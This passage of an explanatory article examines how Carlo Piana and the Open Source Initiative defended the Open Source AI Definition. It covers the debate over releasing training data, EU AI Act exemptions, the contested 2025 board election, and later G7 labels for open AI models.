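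Chestek said that nobody disagreed about the definition's principles, only about how to implement them, and that OSI knew the implementation would change. Critics who think the freedom to study a model includes access to its training data would probably not accept that they disagree only about implementation. Chestek also said that a system with a commercial restriction is not open source, and that OSI can conclude this without examining what the maker disclosed about its data. Hinds offered a similarly practical test, "Can I fork it?", meaning whether someone can take a copy and develop it independently. Scott acknowledged that people on both sides held strong views, some finding the definition too open and others too closed.

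Choudhury called version 1.0 "a stable definition, but it's not permanent". OSI had planned for the AI Committee to suggest revisions every quarter. In December Maffulli told the board that when people asked OSI about the definition, they mainly asked for a roadmap. The following May he presented a Proteus Research study based on stakeholder interviews, and the board decided it needed more time with the results before acting. OSI's minutes of that meeting list the members of four committees, including Piana on three, but do not list the AI Committee.

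## How has Piana defended the definition and the decision not to wait?

In his launch statement, Piana praised the drafting process but didn't argue for the definition itself. He argued for it later, briefly, in three places. The fullest is a set of slides, under his name and the Open Source Initiative's, for EOLE 2024, a conference in Turin on open source law. The slides are mostly fragments, so readers have to infer some steps of the argument. He also gave a comment to the news site The New Stack in December 2024 and wrote a statement for his 2025 re-election campaign.

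### Open source as a means to an end

Piana starts from the claim that open source "is a means to an end", the end being "frictionless, permissionless innovation". People can build on a program without negotiating with its author because they have the four freedoms. In software, those freedoms come from access to the source code and a licence that works mainly through copyright. Piana therefore calls "open source" a synecdoche, a term that names a whole after one of its parts.

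He then says that AI models have no source, and asks which intellectual property right controls a model's weights and architecture. He doesn't answer this in the slides. He seems to mean that the old tools may not work on a model, so a definition should depend on whether people can actually exercise the four freedoms. That would explain why he tells open source lawyers that "Licenses are not central any more". By his count, nine and a half of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition (OSD) concern licensing, and he says "nothing of this makes sense anymore in AI".

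Taken literally, this goes too far, because a bad licence can still take the freedoms away. Piana's own example of a mislabelled model is Meta's Llama, and he objects to its licence, which restricts fields of use and business models. The claim that a good licence is no longer enough is easier to defend, since someone who receives only freely licensed weights can't see how the maker produced them. Piana was also more favourable to the old criteria in his election statement, where he described the OSAID as a suitable way to interpret criterion 2, the rule about source code.

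Bruce Perens, who wrote the OSD, thinks criterion 2 needs no new interpretation. He told Cassel that the OSD already applies to AI and that OSI should have published a procedure for using it. He considers the training data to be the source code, even in a system that keeps learning and adding to it. He also fears that if AI can have its own definition, someone may next write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome.

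### Is training data source code?

Piana rejects Perens's view in one line of the slides: "No, Training data is not 'AI source code'". He lists it as a "bonus point" and gives no argument. The Open Source Initiative comes closest to giving one in its FAQ, where it says that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data.

But if open source is only a means to the four freedoms, it matters less whether data counts as source code, because people might need the data to study a model either way. OSI says training data is important for studying machine-learning systems, and most of the working-group votes for datasets were about studying. Piana has therefore answered Perens, but not critics who want the data so they can understand the model.

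Bradley Kuhn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, is a critic of that kind. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kuhn (2024) complained that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system that meets the definition. He believes public, freely licensed training data is the ideal form for modifying a model. But he isn't sure that requiring it is the only acceptable rule, because training compresses the data into a table of numbers, which he finds philosophically harder than compiled software. Kuhn therefore agrees with Piana that the rules for software don't simply carry over, but he concludes that OSI should have waited.

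The Free Software Foundation (FSF) is stricter. Cassel reports that it will call a machine-learning application free only if the software, the raw training data and the associated scripts all give users the four freedoms. The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to keep medical data private. It would still call the result non-free, but says using it could be "ethically excusable" for a vital job such as diagnosing disease. This is probably the best answer to OSI's medical example, because it separates whether a hospital may use a model from what the developer may call it. A developer with good reasons to withhold patient records could publish everything else and not use the label.

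### Data that nobody may republish

OSI replies that a strict rule would leave open source developers with less training data than their proprietary competitors. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at the code-hosting company GitHub, makes the legal argument in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. EU copyright law lets developers copy protected works for text and data mining, including AI training. Rights holders can opt out, except when the mining is for scientific research. The law doesn't let developers put those works online. A developer could therefore lawfully train on a public web page whose author reserves all rights but hasn't opted out, yet would break the law by publishing a dataset that contains the page.

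Countries disagree about which works are in the public domain, so using only those works doesn't solve the problem. The first version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States, but according to Reda it is still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Anyone who publishes a dataset online has to comply with the law wherever people can download it. OSI also lists privacy rules and the protections for much Indigenous knowledge as obstacles.

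The legal point is strong, but it only justifies withholding data that the law forbids a maker to share. The wording the board approved seems to let makers withhold data they could share, too. Tracy Hinds, who succeeded Piana as chair of the Open Source Initiative, defended the narrower rule when she told The New Stack that the preferred form includes the data "unless it's illegal to distribute".

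The exception for data that is for sale also fits poorly with Piana's stated aim. A builder who has to buy the same images from the same publisher needs that publisher's agreement, so the process is not really permissionless. Piana could answer that the builder can still modify the released weights without asking anyone.

OSI also says mandatory open data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. That niche was already growing when OSI wrote this. In November 2024 the French company Pleias released a dataset of more than 2 trillion tokens of text and described all of it as permissively licensed. Cassel also reports that the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which had endorsed the OSAID, proposed to keep requiring open training data under its own standard. OSI sees no conflict, since it treats the OSAID as a minimum that others may add to. Still, the Alliance's endorsement is weak support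 for not requiring open data, because the Alliance wants a stricter rule for itself.

### Why not wait?

The slides describe a plan to gather consensus before drafting together. "Then hell broke loose", and OSI hurried to go public. Piana defends the hurry in his election statement, *A Vision for OSI's Future* (2025), where he calls it "misguided" to say that OSI should have waited years. He writes that the term "open source" had become valuable, that "opportunistic players" would have diluted its meaning in AI, and that legislation such as the EU's AI Act needed a clear definition at once. He accepts that version 1.0 is imperfect and says OSI must refine it. He had similarly told Cassel that people's understanding of AI "is limited now" and would grow with use.

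The dilution was real, but OSI didn't need a new definition to deal with Llama, because it had already declared that the Llama 2 licence was not open source. The OSAID made a difference for models with unrestricted licences whose makers publish the weights and little else. Even there, OSI can only persuade companies not to misuse the term, because, as Kuhn points out, it failed to secure a trademark on "open source" in its early days.

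Jordan Maris, EU policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), thinks the chance to persuade lawmakers justified the hurry. He had worked on the AI Act's open source exemption as a parliamentary staffer. In a forum discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he recalled that lawmakers repeatedly asked him what open source AI was. One big technology company had told them, in effect, that publishing the weights was enough. This appealed to lawmakers because it removed their worries about training data. Maris argued that if OSI had waited a decade, one or two large companies would have defined the term.

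Kuhn wants OSI to wait about a decade. He notes that the OSD came at least twelve years after free software such as the GNU C Compiler was in wide use, and he expects AI to need at least ten years of thought. Piana's remark about limited understanding supports waiting as much as it supports acting now. The choice depends largely on whether OSI can undo a mistake. Kuhn thinks it can't, because OSI will struggle to tell companies that rely on version 1.0 that their systems no longer qualify. He wanted OSI to publish the same text as "recommendations".

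Maris said he knew of no compliant system that withheld its dataset, although Pythia's data had by then gone offline. If he was roughly right, hardly any developer was using the exception that caused the dispute, so OSI could still have tightened the data rule without disqualifying many systems, and the lock-in that Kuhn feared had not yet happened.

Amanda Brock, who leads the advocacy group OpenUK but was speaking for herself, objected to the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s plan to keep revising the text. She told The New Stack that policymakers see a definition that isn't fixed as a risk and won't adopt it. If she is right, two of Piana's reasons conflict, because a text that OSI can easily correct is less useful to a legislator who needs one now.

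### What the AI Act exempts

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost three months before the board approved version 1.0, so the definition could affect only how people interpret the Act. In the slide presentation *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Maris said that lawmakers wrote an imprecise exemption, companies then exploited it for open washing, and OSI then developed its definition. This slightly oversimplifies the order of events, because OSI held its first drafting meeting in June 2023, long before the exemption was law.

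Piana says in his slides that the Act regulates open source AI "badly, alas!" and lists the main exemptions. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or fall under the rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, are also exempt from some duties if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public.

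Those conditions don't mention training data or training code, so they are closer to open weights than to the OSAID. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a stricter reading. In their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues (2025) complained that large companies restrict how people use their models and withhold code and information about training data. They wanted the Commission to say that such systems are not open source under the Act, and to monitor OSI's work on a definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Face to Face Board Meeting* (2025) minutes describe the letter as part of OSI's own promotion of the OSAID.

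Three months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave them part of what they wanted. Under the guidelines, a licence fails if it permits only research, requires extra licensing above a set number of monthly users, or requires commercial users to get a separate licence. Llama's licence would fail because of its user threshold. The provider also may not charge for access, even indirectly by hosting the only copy on a site with paid advertisements.

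On other points the Commission asks for much less than OSI. It allows a licence to restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate, while the OSAID forbids such restrictions. The provider doesn't have to release training code or a dataset. A company that publishes only weights, with basic documentation and a permissive licence, can therefore get the exemption while failing the OSAID. The Commission recognises that an open source release may reveal little about the training data, so these providers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on. Models that pose systemic risk lose the exemption. The Commission doesn't mention the OSAID in the guidelines' section on open source.

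The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means, so the OSAID may still have some influence. OSI says it also helped to change a draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which would have required developers to prohibit certain uses. But OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* reports an argument based on criterion 6 of the old OSD, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. The OSAID gave OSI something concrete to offer lawmakers, but the Commission didn't need it, so Piana's claim that the Act made an immediate definition necessary is too strong.

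### The costs, and the rule about public support

Piana also said the definition had taken a year of work and led to the loss of a board member, funding and sleep. He didn't name the board member or the lost funders, or give reasons for either loss. He weighed the lost funding against a quarter of a million dollars from the Sloan Foundation. He said he had left as chair on the day of the release, a few days before the planned handover.

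In his election statement, Piana described an agreement among OSI's directors that they may disagree internally but must support the board's final decisions in public. "This is not censorship; it is good governance", he wrote. Directors have a legal duty to act in OSI's interest, and in his view they damage its credibility if they contradict it in public. He said those who can't accept this should step aside.

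McCoy Smith, another candidate, agreed with him in the same forum thread. He compared the rule to "disagree and commit", a principle at a former employer, where people argued freely until the company decided and then presented a united front. Boards commonly do this, but it prevents OSI's members from hearing a sitting director say that a decision was a mistake. The minutes show how directors voted but rarely give their reasons.

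The rule also makes Piana's defence weak evidence of his private opinion. He made all three statements after the vote, when by his own account he had to support the definition whatever he thought of it. The statements are still good evidence of the case for the definition. Nothing in the record suggests that he had doubts, but the rule would have kept them private. His motion to adopt the text is better evidence of his opinion, because directors could vote as they liked and two of them had opposed the June resolution. The same caution applies to the directors who defended the definition at All Things Open.

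### The 2025 election

Piana's seat was one of three the board expected to fill in March 2025, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). Kuhn had announced in October that he would run on a single issue. He wanted OSI to repeal the OSAID, reissue it as recommendations and admit that it had published the definition too soon. Kuhn and Piana both ran in the affiliate election, and Kuhn shared a reform platform with Richard Fontana.

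Luke Faraone, a Debian developer with similar views, tried to join them as a candidate in the poll of individual members. OSI refused the nomination because it arrived after 11:59 pm UTC on 17 February. The notices had given the date but no time zone, and Faraone had assumed there were about three hours left. FOSS Force's *Is OSAID to Blame for OSI’s Latest Election Misstep?* reports that Sam Johnston and others suspected OSI of wanting to keep out a critic, but it offers no direct evidence.

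A second dispute began an hour after voting closed on 17 March, when OSI emailed candidates that it would consider only those who signed the board agreement within two days. In *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?*, Kuhn (2025) wrote that OSI had told candidates at orientation meetings that only the winners would have to sign. The agreement contained a clause that he and Fontana had campaigned to rewrite. OSI then excluded three candidates, two for not signing the current agreement and one for returning it late. Its announcement, *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (Open Source Initiative, 2025), didn't name them.

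| Poll | Seats | Candidates counted | Valid ballots | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 2 | 4 | 47 | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle |
| Individual members | 1 | 5 | 148 | McCoy Smith |

Piana and Smith had both defended the OSAID in their campaigns, so the result was clearly not a victory for repeal. But the election wasn't a referendum on the definition, because voters were choosing people, and Piana also campaigned on OSI's professional staff and its policy work. OSI removed three candidates after people had voted. The polls for the three seats drew fewer than 200 valid ballots and only advise the board, which makes the appointments. In April, OSI itself called its elections "a poor vehicle" for feedback on its direction and promised better ones. It also decided to ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they are nominated.

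### Since the election

Maffulli left OSI in October 2025 to work on open source AI and data governance, according to the Open Source Initiative (2025). Deborah Bryant ran the organisation until Duane O'Brien became executive director in April 2026. FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still worried about the OSAID and the election.

The most important development for the definition came on 29 May 2026, when the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a non-binding document with four labels for AI models, from "Weights Available" to "Open Source AI with Open Data". OSI staff helped draft it over three months. The ministers wrote that the meaning of open source AI "remains contested" and that openness "is not binary". Maffulli, by contrast, had insisted in 2025 that open source is a yes-or-no threshold.

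The G7's "Open Source AI" label follows the OSAID's description of data information almost point by point, but the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the label narrows the exception for training data. A maker may withhold the data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The arguments about medical records and copyright support this narrower rule.

| | OSAID 1.0 | Commission guidelines | G7 "Open Source AI" |
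|---|---|---|---|
| Licence may bar commercial use | No | No | No |
| Licence may bar dangerous uses | No | Yes, if proportionate | No |
| Maker must release training code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maker must release training data | No, but must describe all of it | No, but must publish a summary | Yes, unless sharing is impossible |

Few makers of leading models meet either OSI's or the G7's standard. The analyst firm RedMonk, whose Stephen O'Grady had opposed extending the term "open source" to AI, called adoption of the OSAID "minimal". Of the 40 models in the sample for RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* that weren't closed, none qualified as open source AI under the G7's labels. Half had restrictive licences and half were open weights. The sample left out OLMo and Pythia because RedMonk didn't consider them competitive. The three near misses RedMonk names, from IBM, Meta and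 DeepSeek, all lacked the full training code. They would fail the OSAID for the same reason, so a looser rule on training data wouldn't have helped them.

Companies may be getting more careful about calling models "open source". According to a post in EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), Meta called its Muse Spark model "open-weight" when it released the weights in October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions. One release isn't enough to credit OSI with the change, but Piana wanted companies to make this distinction.

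OSI has not yet made the revision that Piana promised. Speakers at an All Things Open conference session in October 2025, *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), were due to present recommendations to the board for an updated version. A year later, version 1.0 was still in place, and OSI held the first of its Open Source AI Salons on 21 October 2026 in Raleigh. In its invitation, *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), OSI asked a small group of experts to examine the definition's impact and shape how people apply it.

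Piana's election statement seems to be his last substantial public defence of the definition. He was still a director in September 2025, when the board met in Brussels and Maffulli gave his parting comments. Piana seconded Chris Aniszczyk's motion to thank Maffulli for his service, including his dedication to creating the OSAID.
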